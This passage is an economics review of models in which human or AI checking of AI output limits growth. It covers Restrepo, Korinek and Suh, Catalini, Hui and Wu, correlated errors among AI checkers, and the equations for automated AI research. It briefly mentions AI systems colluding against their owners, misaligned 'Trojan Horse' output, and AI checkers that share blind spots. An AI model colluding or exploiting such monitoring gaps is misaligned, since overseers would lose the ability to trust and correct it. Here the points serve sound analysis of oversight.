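The list of tasks is fixed, and Restrepo explicitly called it finite in an earlier draft from July 2025. Adding tasks would make little difference to the end state if AI could learn each new one. The result would change only if essential new tasks kept appearing before AI had learned the previous ones, because there would then always be a bottleneck task that only people could do.

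### What this means for checking

Restrepo doesn't discuss the checking of AI output, and describes AI systems that "do not require human input, guidance, or effort to perform their tasks". But the argument applies to checking as it does to any other task, so machines will take it over if it is essential.

A small example, not from the paper, shows how this happens. Output requires both drafting and checking, combined as in the earlier example for Jones and Tonetti's model (1/Y = 1/X₁ + 1/X₂). Machines do the drafting, and one unit of human labour goes entirely into checking. Matching a person takes one unit of computing power in drafting but 100 in checking.

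| Computing power | Output if only people can check | Output if AI can check too | Checkers' share of income if AI can check too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 9.1 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 83 | 1% |

Firms start using AI to check when computing power passes 10, even though checking takes AI 100 times as much computing power as drafting. Output then has no upper limit, and it grows almost in proportion to computing power once computing power is far above 100. If AI learned to check only once computing power reached 1,000, output would jump ninefold and the human checkers' pay would fall by about a sixth.

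AI checkers would need checking too. Suppose every hour of AI work, including checking, needs six minutes of checking. If AI does all the checking, an hour of useful work takes 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + … hours, or about 1.11. The new work then raises α by 11% and lowers output by 10%, but growth continues at the same rate. Even if people made the final check, two layers of AI checking could cut their time from six minutes to 3.6 seconds for each hour of AI work.

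That calculation assumes that each layer catches what the previous one missed. The assumption fails if an AI and its AI checker make the same mistakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues, in a direct reply to Restrepo, that the cost of human verification limits growth, not the cost of automation.

AI already does some of this work. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for solving abstract visual puzzles in which several AI agents write and test programs, and another component inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The agents can test their programs on the worked examples that come with the puzzles. Legal briefs and business plans don't come with such examples, so it may be harder for AI to take over checking them.

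### Whether enough computing power can do any job

Restrepo's argument depends on α being finite for every task. The hardest cases for this assumption are jobs in which people value human contact. Restrepo answers that enough computing power can make up for its absence. He argues that few people would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI that was always available, knew them perfectly and matched the best therapists in the world. If AI needs extra ability to make up for not being human, α is higher but still finite.

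Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give sport as a counterexample in *Discussion*, their comment on Restrepo's chapter. Spectators care about human struggle and achievement, so no amount of computing power can replace an athlete. They suggest a weaker premise that would preserve most of the results: AI needs to do only enough tasks for output to grow without limit, which is possible even with a fixed number of athletes.

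This weaker premise works for sport but not for every kind of checking. If hospitals could not use an AI's diagnosis until a doctor had approved it, more diagnoses would be worthless without more approvals. This kind of output could grow without limit only if AI did the approving too.

Thompson and colleagues also warn that some tasks may need far more computing power than others. Their example is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar rules. In August 2025 the best AI scored 16%, compared with 62% for the average person, even though the cost per puzzle had risen more than a thousandfold.

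That example is out of date. In its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize (2025) reported a score of 37.6% for a commercial model, at $2.20 a puzzle. By December 2026, Frieder's system had scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard in a twelve-hour run on four graphics chips. The scores may come from different sets of puzzles, but they suggest that better methods can quickly reduce the computing power a task needs. They aren't evidence about tasks that people value because a person does them.

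### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, account for new tasks by dividing work into much smaller units. Much like Davidson, they argue that innovation creates new jobs only by recombining existing "atomistic" tasks, the small mental steps that make up a job. Prompt engineering, for instance, involves deciding what output one wants, writing an instruction, and reading and evaluating the result, all of which people did before chatbots existed.

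On this view, checking AI output creates no new task for AI to learn, but it can change how much of each old task the economy needs. If AI produces ten times as many reports, evaluating reports may become a larger part of all work. Korinek and Suh's formula gives each atomistic task a fixed weight, so it doesn't account for this change.

They arrange tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs to do them. A rising threshold separates the tasks machines can do from those only people can do. The results depend on whether complexity has an upper limit. If it does, which makes sense if human brains have finite abilities, machines reach full automation at a definite date. If there is no limit, some tasks always remain beyond the threshold.

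Wages depend on a race between automation and investment. While people are scarce relative to the tasks that only they can do, they earn more than machines. That advantage disappears if the amount of capital per worker falls below:

(share of tasks automated) / (share not automated)

The simulations begin with 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital per worker. If investment added nothing to that capital, workers would lose their advantage once machines could do 82% of tasks, well before full automation. With σ at 0.5, the four scenarios turn out as follows:

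| Scenario | Pace of automation | Output growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | About 2% a year | Rise roughly with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | 18% a year in the long run | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | 18% a year in the long run, with an earlier take-off | Collapse after about 3 years |
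| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, then a long tail | Slows towards 2% a year, according to the model's equations | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

After the collapse, workers earn the same as an equivalent machine, which at these settings is about 36% of their starting wage. But Restrepo finds that total wages after full automation are at least as high as before. The two results are consistent because Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no machines, but workers start out earning much more because machines already do most tasks. Thompson and colleagues similarly say it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

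The 18% comes mainly from the assumption that a machine produces half its own value each year, not from an estimate of what AI can do. If a machine produced 30% of its value instead, long-run growth would be 8%.

Korinek and Suh also consider AI that automates research, and find that output could then become infinite in a finite time. This can't happen in Restrepo's model because computing power follows a path set in advance. In Korinek and Suh's model, economic growth makes it possible to build more machines to do research, much as in Jones and Tonetti's simulations.

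#### An endless range of tasks as a supply of new work

The scenarios with no limit on complexity also show what would happen if AI kept creating work that only people could do. In the output formula, people are equally productive at every task, so only the share of tasks that machines can't do matters. An old task that is too complex for machines counts the same as a new one that AI has just created and only people can do.

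With σ at 0.5, long-run growth is twice the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks, up to a maximum of 18%. If machines take over 8% of the remaining human tasks each year, output eventually grows by 16% a year. If using AI also creates new human tasks equal to 3% of the remaining ones each year, the human share shrinks by only 5% a year and growth falls to 10%, a cut of more than a third.

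Wages also keep rising in both cases. They grow fastest when the human share shrinks by 9% a year, but collapse if it shrinks by more than 18% a year, because investment can't keep up. An endless supply of human work doesn't protect wages if AI automates it too quickly.

If complexity has an upper limit, new work can only postpone full automation. Korinek and Suh cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading AI systems doubled about every six months. If the threshold rose at that pace, a supervision task 1,000 times as complex as the hardest existing task would delay full automation by about five years.

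The endless range still represents AI-created work imperfectly. Korinek and Suh fix in advance how fast the human share shrinks, so their model would not show a backlog of checking after a sudden increase in AI use.

### Work that people keep for themselves

People may also keep some tasks even after AI can do them. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) interprets the endless range of tasks as including those "that we choose not to automate". Korinek and Suh call the jobs that people might keep "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples.

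They simulate a government that limits automation so that wages grow as fast as possible. In the baseline AGI scenario, the limits start to restrict automation after 14 years. Wages then keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it loses almost all of the output that full automation would have made possible.

This government still lets machines take over more tasks each year, and permanently reserving a share of tasks for people would have a stronger effect. The model's equations imply that output would level off at about 12 times its starting level if society always kept 10% of tasks for people, and at about 127 times if it kept 3%. In the 10% case, wages would end up at nearly ten times their starting level, instead of falling by almost two thirds.

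Restrepo lists judicial work as possibly supplementary, in which case reserving it for people would not limit growth. In Korinek and Suh's formula, every task is essential, so reserving even a small share of tasks for people eventually stops growth. Whether a requirement for human checking matters in the long run depends on whether the economy can keep growing without more of the work it covers. Requiring a person to approve every payment would noticeably affect growth, unlike requiring a person to judge poetry competitions.

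#### Law and liability

In Restrepo's model, firms automate a task as soon as doing so is profitable, but a law could require people to do the checks. A check could then remain essential without being automated, as in the column of the earlier example where only people can check. In that case, output never exceeds 1, however much computing power the economy has.

The pressure to repeal such a law would grow as the law held back more output. In the example, repeal would raise output 83-fold when computing power reached 10,000. Korinek and Suh expect a similar change of attitude if machines become much better than people. For instance, if AI judges were demonstrably fairer than human ones, it might become untenable to leave decisions to people. But the checkers in the example would be earning almost all of the economy's income, so they would have a strong reason to defend the law.

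Liability may limit growth less than a legal duty to have a person check the work. Suppose customers want a person or company to pay for the damage if an AI-designed bridge collapses. More computing power can make the design safer, but it can't replace a liable party. But the engineering firm could accept liability and buy insurance without anyone reading the design, just as a manufacturer can be responsible for a product that no employee inspected. Liability would create a bottleneck only if insurers or courts also required a person to spend time on each design. Even then, a busy engineer might sign hundreds of designs a day without reading them, which would remove the bottleneck along with the protection that human review was meant to provide.

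#### Independent checkers

People may also want the checker to be independent of the system it checks, as an auditor is of the company it audits. This is a reason not to let an AI approve its own work, but the checker doesn't necessarily have to be a person. A different AI, built by another company and trained on other data, might be independent enough. People would have a lasting role only if all the available AI systems were too similar, or if the check was for something no AI could be trusted to report, such as whether AI systems were working together against their owners.

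### How long the transition could take

Restrepo's main results describe where the economy ends up and give no dates. In one of the two kinds of transition the model allows, AI can already do the tasks but computing power is scarce. Firms then automate the tasks that need the least computing power first, and wages change gradually. People would then keep doing the checking for a long time if it took much more computing power than the work being checked.

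If computing power is plentiful but nobody knows how to automate a task, the people who do it can earn very high wages until a breakthrough lets AI do it, and then their pay drops suddenly. Checkers, for example, might be among the best-paid workers in the economy shortly before AI replaces them.

Restrepo's own figures suggest that computing power could be scarce for some time. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, citing a 2023 source, and a human brain's at between 10^16 and 10^18. On those figures, the world's computers matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If capacity doubled every year, it would take 16 to 23 years to match the brains of eight billion people. AI could transform the economy much sooner if it needed less computing power than a brain does for the same work, as it already does for arithmetic.

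Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing power will keep growing as quickly as it has. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by 4% a year between 2015 and 2018, although graphics chips, which do most AI work, kept improving for longer. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have.

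Cost can also delay automation long after it becomes technically possible. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do. The study estimated that employing people for these tasks would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. If a firm needs to inspect only a few hundred items a day, developing an AI system to inspect them may never save enough to cover its cost. General-purpose AI weakens this argument, since one system can inspect many kinds of items without separate development for each.

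Even if AI eventually does all the new work, a forecast for the next 10 or 20 years has to estimate how long people will keep doing it. Jones and Tonetti's results similarly depend on how quickly machines take over the weak links.

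## Catalini, Hui and Wu's model of human verification as the limit

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a working paper released in February 2026, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that AI's output will grow faster than people's ability to verify it, and that only verified work will add to the economy. Their "verification" includes checking individual outputs, overseeing how AI behaves and taking responsibility when it fails. Restrepo expects the opposite, that firms will automate any checking that growth depends on.

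### Two costs and four zones

The model compares two costs for every task. The first is the cost of having AI do it:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

Knowledge includes both public science and companies' private data. As computing power and knowledge grow, this cost falls for every task. The second is the cost of having a person verify the result:

cost to verify = w × t / S

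Here w is the checker's wage, S is the checker's experience, and t is the feedback time, which is how long a mistake takes to appear. A programming error may appear in milliseconds, while a bad investment in a start-up may take years to show. Catalini, Hui and Wu count the wait as a cost because whoever vouches for the work is responsible for it the whole time. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can foresee problems without waiting for them.

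A firm uses AI for a task if that costs less than paying a person to do it. It has the result verified if that costs less than its verification budget, B, the most it will pay for safety. These two comparisons divide tasks into four zones. The table uses made-up figures to show one task, planning the repairs to a bridge, in each zone. An engineer charges $100 to write the plan, and B is $50.

| What changes | Cost to automate | Feedback time (t) | Experience (S) | Cost to verify | Zone |
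|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $500 | 10 | 10 | $100 | Pure Tacit: people do it, and nobody can afford to verify it |
| Sensors reveal wear sooner | $500 | 4 | 10 | $40 | Human Artisan: people do it, and others can verify it |
| Computing gets cheaper | $5 | 4 | 10 | $40 | Safe Industrial: AI does it, and people verify it |
| Checkers become less experienced | $5 | 4 | 6 | $67 | Runaway Risk: AI does it, and nobody verifies it |

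The AI works just as well in the last row as in the row above. The only difference is that verifying its plan now costs more than the firm will pay.

Catalini, Hui and Wu summarize the whole economy with two numbers. The measurability gap is the share of tasks AI can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to verify. The verifiable share is the part of AI's work that people can afford to verify. Suppose AI can do 60% of tasks and people can verify 50%, but only 35% are tasks that AI can do and people can verify. The gap is 10 percentage points, yet AI does 25% of all tasks unverified. The gap can therefore be small even when a lot of AI work goes unchecked, so the verifiable share is the better guide.

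### How verified work becomes output

Output in the model depends on knowledge, ordinary capital and labour. Labour combines two kinds of work:

labour = H^(1 − α) × M^α

H is people's capacity to steer and verify AI, which equals the time they spend on it multiplied by their experience. M is measurable work, the kind that data can describe well enough for AI to learn it. The exponent α sets how much M matters. People and AI are interchangeable within M, but only verified AI work counts:

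M = human time + s × AI labour

Here s is the share of AI's work that humans can verify. If s is 40%, the other 60% adds nothing to output, even when it is correct.

### How the supply of checkers shrinks

People build up the experience they need for verification by doing routine work, which is also the work AI takes over first. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the Missing Junior Loop. In the simple version of their model, experience changes each year by:

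time spent on routine work + time spent on practice − d × S

Experience fades at rate d. If people spend half their time on routine work and d is 5% a year, S settles at 10, as in the first three rows of the table. If AI then cuts routine work to 30% of their time, S falls towards 6. After about 14 years, S drops below 8 and verifying the bridge plan goes over budget. Spending another 10% of their time on practice would stop the fall at 8.

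At that pace, the loss of experience would matter little for a forecast to 2030 but a great deal for one to 2050. Catalini, Hui and Wu propose that AI could supply the practice through realistic simulations, but they admit that this has a limit, because AI could learn any task that a simulation captures perfectly.

They cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues as evidence that the loss has begun. The study found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, concentrated where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it. This is evidence about hiring, and it doesn't yet show whether the next generation will be worse at checking.

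*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents a model in which growth can suffer even if firms hire as many beginners as before. Beginners learn by working for an expert and later become as skilled as that expert was. When machines take over some of the beginners' tasks, the best experts need fewer beginners, so some beginners end up with worse mentors. Output rises at first, but growth then slows because the best methods spread to fewer people.

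Ide also finds two cases in which growth speeds up instead. In the first, automation lets the best experts run so many more projects that they take on more beginners overall. In the second, technology creates new labour-intensive tasks, and the best experts hire more beginners to do them. Checking AI's work could have the same effect if experts gave the job to beginners and the beginners learned from it.

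The supply of checkers also shrinks at the senior end, because when experts correct an AI's mistakes, their corrections become training data that helps AI do the task without them. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the Codifier's Curse. Experts as a group would gain by withholding what they know, but if one refuses to sell it, another will sell. Records of these corrections can also make verification cheaper, since checkers can use past failures to decide where to look. Catalini, Hui and Wu recommend collecting such records for this reason, but their formula for the cost to verify has no term for them.

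The role of wages is less clear. If experts' pay rises faster than their speed, a more experienced checker costs more per task. Catalini, Hui and Wu use this to explain why firms skip expert review in fields such as corporate strategy. But under the same assumption, a fall in S would make verification cheaper, which reverses the Missing Junior Loop. The two arguments are compatible only if S means one checker's experience in the argument about expert review and the whole economy's supply of it in the Missing Junior Loop.

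### Why firms deploy unchecked work

A firm that skips verification saves money immediately, and other people may bear most of the harm. Suppose an unchecked AI plan for the bridge causes $200 of damage on average, and the firm has to pay for a tenth of it.

| Option | Cost to the firm | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer writes the plan | $100 | $100 |
| AI writes it and a person verifies it | $72 | $72 |
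| AI writes it and nobody verifies it | $25 | $205 |

The firm chooses the option that is worst for everyone else. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would have the plan verified even at $67, because that still costs less than hiring the engineer to write the plan. The verification budget therefore depends on both the law and technology. Catalini, Hui and Wu recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance to increase that budget.

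Firms also underinvest in verification because when one develops a better way to test AI agents, its competitors can learn from it without sharing the cost. Catalini told MIT Sloan that competitive pressure makes it unrealistic to restrict AI to assisting people, and that policymakers should instead make sure verification is part of how firms use AI.

#### Rising GDP without more useful output

The model has a name for unverified AI work that fails to do what people wanted, the "Trojan Horse" externality. Its amount is:

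(1 − alignment) × (1 − s) × AI labour

Alignment measures, from 0 to 1, how closely AI pursues what people intended. The model's production formula leaves out unverified work, but GDP would include it because customers pay before the faults appear. One of the paper's examples is Zillow Offers, a house-buying business whose purchases looked like growth until it had to resell homes that its pricing algorithm had overvalued. The business closed in 2021.

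Suppose AI writes 100 reports one year and 300 the next, and people can verify only 60 in either year. Sales triple, but verified work stays the same, so there is no gain in the model. This result assumes that every unchecked report is worthless. If three quarters of the unchecked reports are sound, the total number of sound reports rises from 90 to 240. The extra bad reports would cancel that gain only if each did three times as much harm as a sound report does good. That much harm is plausible for bridge designs or security software but unlikely for most marketing copy.

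### Whether the equations support the claim

Catalini, Hui and Wu give no growth rate or date for any of the model's outcomes. They do not calibrate the model to data, and their graphs are illustrations. They take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given. In the introduction, they predict that AI will transform the world economy within 12 to 24 months, but this prediction doesn't come from the equations. The magazine Farsight described the paper as a model, a scenario, a warning and a set of recommendations at once.

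The equations also don't fully support the claim that verification caps growth. The formula for labour has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of the other. With α at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in verified AI work raises labour tenfold even if people's capacity to verify never changes. If the elasticity were 0.5, the same increase would less than double labour. The formula has no weak links, although Catalini, Hui and Wu call verification "the ultimate weak link", borrowing the idea from Jones and Tonetti. They chose the formula because it is easy to work with.

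Verification in the core model doesn't take more time as AI does more work, either. The verifiable share depends on the cost of verifying each kind of task, not on how many times AI does it. If firms ran ten times as many agents on the same tasks, verified work would rise tenfold with no extra hours of checking. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue elsewhere in the paper that the number of agents will outrun the supply of checkers, but to include that, the model would need a limit on how much AI work each checker can handle, which GATE also lacks.

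Even the "Trojan Horse" externality doesn't stop growth in these equations. It uses up capital in proportion to the amount of AI labour, which is a fixed proportion of capital, so at worst it acts like faster wear and tear on machines. The economy would be poorer, but it would keep growing as long as knowledge advanced.

The claim that human verification is the limit is partly true by definition. When a check is specified well enough for software to do it, such as a test that a program must pass, Catalini, Hui and Wu reclassify it as measurable work, so "verification" covers only the checks that software can't yet do. They accept that this set shrinks as measurement improves. Their forecast therefore depends on how fast it shrinks, which they don't estimate.

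The comparison with people is also incomplete, because economies have always relied on a lot of unverified human work. A human investor's decision, for example, can't be verified for years. Unchecked AI work is a new danger only if it is less reliable than the human work it replaces, if nobody is liable for it, or if many copies of an AI make the same mistake at once.

### When AI checks AI

The model also allows AI to verify work. The cost of verification is then the lower of a human checker's cost and an AI checker's cost, and the AI checker's cost falls as computing power grows. Eventually people could have almost all of AI's work verified cheaply, but Catalini, Hui and Wu call this an illusion because an AI checker with a similar design and training to the AI it checks will have the same blind spots and approve the mistakes that matter most.

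They represent this with a "correlation penalty" that makes alignment decay faster when AI does the verifying. In the long run, alignment settles at:

oversight time / (oversight time + decay rate × gap)

Alignment is 20% if people spend a tenth of their time on oversight, the gap is 0.4 and the decay rate is 1. If AI checking carries a penalty that multiplies the decay rate by five, alignment falls to about 5% with the same gap. But Catalini, Hui and Wu also say that AI checking closes the measured gap, and with a gap of zero the formula gives perfect alignment, whatever the penalty. Their warning therefore follows only if AI checks don't reduce the gap that drives the decay at all. They say that the penalty is much greater than 1 but don't estimate it.

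#### How often AI checkers share mistakes

Researchers have since measured how far the mistakes of different AI models overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models with downloadable weights judge whether short claims were true. If two checkers wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, the share that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + c × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

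The correlation between the two checkers' mistakes is c. Suppose each checker accepts 20% of false claims. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept the same false claim only 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, the figure Gorbett and colleagues found for the models' written answers, this rises to 8%. The correlation doubles the number of errors that both miss, but the second checker still catches 60% of the errors the first one misses.

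The relative penalty for correlated errors grows as checkers improve. If each checker accepted only 1% of false claims and the correlation stayed at 0.25, together they would miss about 0.26%, which is 26 times as much as independent checkers would. That is still far less than the 8% that the weaker pair misses, so AI checking remains useful even though shared blind spots make it worse than it appears.

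Using models from different developers helps only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activity. The accuracy of the individual checkers mattered more. They tested short, fixed claims and note that mistakes may overlap more when one model reviews another's writing.

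Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested that kind of review on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same kind of model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's leading model raised this to 56.7%. But that wasn't significantly better than using the other company's model for both reviews, so the gain may have come from that model being a better reviewer rather than from its being different from the one that wrote the material.

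Other evidence is mixed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports overlapping mistakes between two kinds of AI judge, and between judges from different companies. But in an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an AI judge flagged an answer once it was shown three passages it had not seen before. So some apparent blind spots come from missing information, which is much easier to fix than shared training.

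### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematicians can check proofs in a way that avoids shared blind spots. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker tests whether every step follows from the rules. The program hasn't learned from data, so it doesn't share the flaws of an AI that wrote the proof. A false proof will fail even if the AI is unreliable or deceptive. Checking also takes little human time, however long the proof is.

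Catalini, Hui and Wu accept this exception. They list mathematical proofs and protein-folding predictions as "easy verification", where people can confirm an answer without understanding how AI found it. Verification doesn't limit growth for such work. How much the exception matters depends on how much other work a program can check in the same way.

| Work | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
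|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Every step | Whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended |
| Delivery schedule | Whether every trip fits the vehicles and working hours | Whether the listed requirements are complete |
| Physics calculation | Signs and conserved quantities, such as energy | Whether the equations suit the problem |
| Software | Whether it passes its tests | Behaviour that no test covers, including security holes |
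| Legal brief | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether they support the argument |
| Business strategy | Very little before the results come in | Nearly everything |

Work near the top resembles proofs because people can write down exactly what counts as correct before AI starts, and a program can test all of it at once. Further down, a program can reject some wrong answers but can't confirm a right one. In a genetics example from *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a candidate gene can pass several quick tests and fail only when a program scans a longer stretch of DNA.

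People can sometimes move work up the table by making it easier to check. If engineers state precisely what a program must do, a proof checker can confirm that the code does it in every case, which tests alone can't. This takes extra effort, much of which AI can do. Work in medicine and strategy is harder to move because the answer depends on facts that nobody will know for years.

Even with perfect automatic checking, people would still have to decide what they want. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models human effort as proportional to a project's size and divides it into specifying whatever is new and reviewing the result. Suppose a project that would take 100 hours needs 10 hours of specification and 20 of review. Automatic checking can remove the 20 hours of review, but a project ten times as large still needs about ten times as much specification, so people's time remains a limit in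 this model, though a looser one.

### Checking a chain of AI steps once

People don't have to check every step of AI's work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm that can let AI do several steps in a row and have a person check only the final result. For example, AI might find data, analyse it and draft a report, and the data scientist reads only the report. If the result is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain. The expected human time is:

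time to check the last step / probability that every step succeeds

In one of their examples, a person would take 39 units of time to do three steps. The person is better than AI at the first two when each step is considered separately, and giving only the third to AI reduces the total to 35.4. Letting AI do all three reduces it to 15.6, even though AI fails at the middle step 70% of the time. The person checks the result about four times on average, but each check is quick compared with doing the work.

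This makes the effect of better AI uneven. In a second example, with two steps, raising AI's success rate on the easier step from 50% to 92% lowers human time from 14 units to about 10, while a human still does the harder step. Raising the rate from 92% to 99% lowers human time to 4.5 units, because AI is then reliable enough to do both steps as a chain. A straight-line forecast based on the early gains would miss this sharper drop.

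The formula also implies that the checking time per completed step could fall quickly as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose every step is equally difficult and checking a chain takes six minutes, whatever its length. If AI succeeds at 90% of steps, the best chain has nine or ten steps, and checking takes about 1.7 minutes per completed step. At 99%, the best chain has about 100 steps, and checking takes 10 seconds per completed step. At 99.9%, checking takes one second per completed step. Each tenfold fall in AI's failure rate lets one person check about ten times as much work.

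That result depends on a long chain taking no longer to check than a short one. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains could take longer to check but leave this out to keep the model simple. If checking took six minutes for every step in the chain, chaining would save no time. Demirer and colleagues also assume that the person notices every failure by looking at the final result. But a report can read well even if the AI used the wrong data three steps earlier, and the reader may have to retrace the work to find out.

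Checking partway through a job can cost less than checking only at the end. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of a job that is checked every k steps, where a failure means repeating only the steps since the last check. Take a job of 100 steps in which AI fails at 1% of steps and a check costs ten times as much as a step. The whole job costs as much as 1,111 steps if every step is checked, 300 if the only check is at the end, and 180 if there is a check every 25 steps. These figures are for a checker that never makes mistakes.

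Some evidence suggests that firms already use AI in chains. Demirer and colleagues combined records of the tasks people give to Anthropic's Claude with descriptions of business processes whose steps are in a known order. The steps that AI does are next to each other far more often than they would be by chance, and AI is more likely to do a given step if it also does the neighbouring ones. This is consistent with people doing fewer checks, but the data don't include how long anyone spends checking. The model also fixes the list of steps in advance, so it leaves out any new security or coordination work that longer chains might require.

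## Models of AI that speeds up AI research

The fastest takeoff forecasts come from models that leave out the rest of the economy. In these models, AI does the research that improves AI, and progress accelerates if each improvement arrives sooner than the last. Most of them rely on the same equation, from which we can calculate how much checking would stop the acceleration.

### The research equation

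Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Progress in that model depends on the number of researchers and on how much they have already discovered. With AI in place of the researchers, the equation becomes:

progress = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, and progress is how much A rises in a year. C is the computing power that runs AI researchers. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so C × A is the amount of AI labour. λ is the parallelization exponent, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and δ sets the overall speed.

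If C stays fixed, progress is proportional to A^(1 + λ − β), and the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). When λ is larger than β, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. When the two are equal, A grows at a constant percentage rate. When λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Most other authors use r for the returns to research effort, λ/β, as do the calculations below. The research organisation Forethought defines this r in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) as the number of times output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, Ord's exponent is 1.2 and r is 1.5. Both measures exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but λ − β, not λ/β, determines how sharply growth speeds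 up.

The equation assumes that all researchers are AI systems that spend all their time on research. It includes no people and no checking. It also measures only efficiency, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and notes that a true model of rising intelligence is still missing.

### Adding checking to the equation

The table shows the effect checking would have if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. The example, which is not from Ord's paper, sets the speed of research so that the first doubling of A takes a year if nobody checks anything.

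| Use of AI labour | Exponent of A | Time for ten doublings of A |
|---|---|---|
| All of it does research | 1.2 | 5.8 years |
| Half of it always does checking | 1.2 | 8.8 years |
| The share left for research falls as A^(−0.5) | 0.9 | 15 years |
| A fixed number of people must check all of it | 0.6 | 58 years |

In the second row, research has half as much labour and runs at 0.5^0.6, or 66%, of its former speed. Progress slows by only a third because a smaller workforce duplicates less work. The exponent doesn't change, so progress still accelerates.

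In the third row, the labour doing research is C × A × A^(−0.5), which grows only as fast as the square root of A. The exponent is 1 + 0.3 − 0.4, or 0.9, so each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. This could happen if every AI researcher had to compare its work with that of a growing number of others. But it is an extreme case, because after ten doublings 97% of AI labour would be spent on these comparisons.

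In the last row, the amount of AI labour that people can check never grows, however efficient AI becomes. Progress continues but keeps slowing. It would accelerate again only if the checkers became at least 4.6 times as fast for every tenfold increase in AI labour.

In general, acceleration lasts as long as the share of labour left for research falls more slowly than A^−(1 − 1/r). If r is 1.5 and AI labour grows a thousandfold, at least a tenth of it must still be doing research for the acceleration to continue. So if AI can do the checking, only a very heavy burden would end the acceleration in this example, though a much lighter one would be enough if r were lower.

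### Estimates of the returns to research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on r. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper relies on a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. These estimates are highly uncertain, and the 90% range extends below 1 for two of the subfields.

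The next table applies the rule above to these estimates and to Tadepalli's efficiency estimate. It shows the share of AI labour that must still be doing research after a thousandfold increase if acceleration is to last, assuming all AI labour did research at the start.

| r | Where the value comes from | Share that must still do research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | Tadepalli | 64% |
| 1.2 | Lowest estimate in Chan and colleagues | 32% |
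| 1.5 | Example above | 10% |
| 1.9 | Highest estimate in Chan and colleagues | 4% |

Checking would have to take up a little over a third of AI labour before it mattered at the top of the table, and almost all of it at the bottom.

Checking counts as new work here only when it exceeds the usual amount, because Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by the number of people publishing in a field, and those people already spent part of their time testing code and reviewing each other's results.

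Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress would speed up after full automation. Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ is at most 1. With λ at 0.6 and the same r, a tenfold speed-up would take about three years instead of a year and a half. An estimate of r can show whether progress accelerates, but the pace also depends on λ.

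#### Four frictions, and where oversight appears

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could prevent or slow an explosion:

- Returns diminish, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's efforts.
- Research needs computing power for experiments and data for training.
- Some tasks may be hard to automate.
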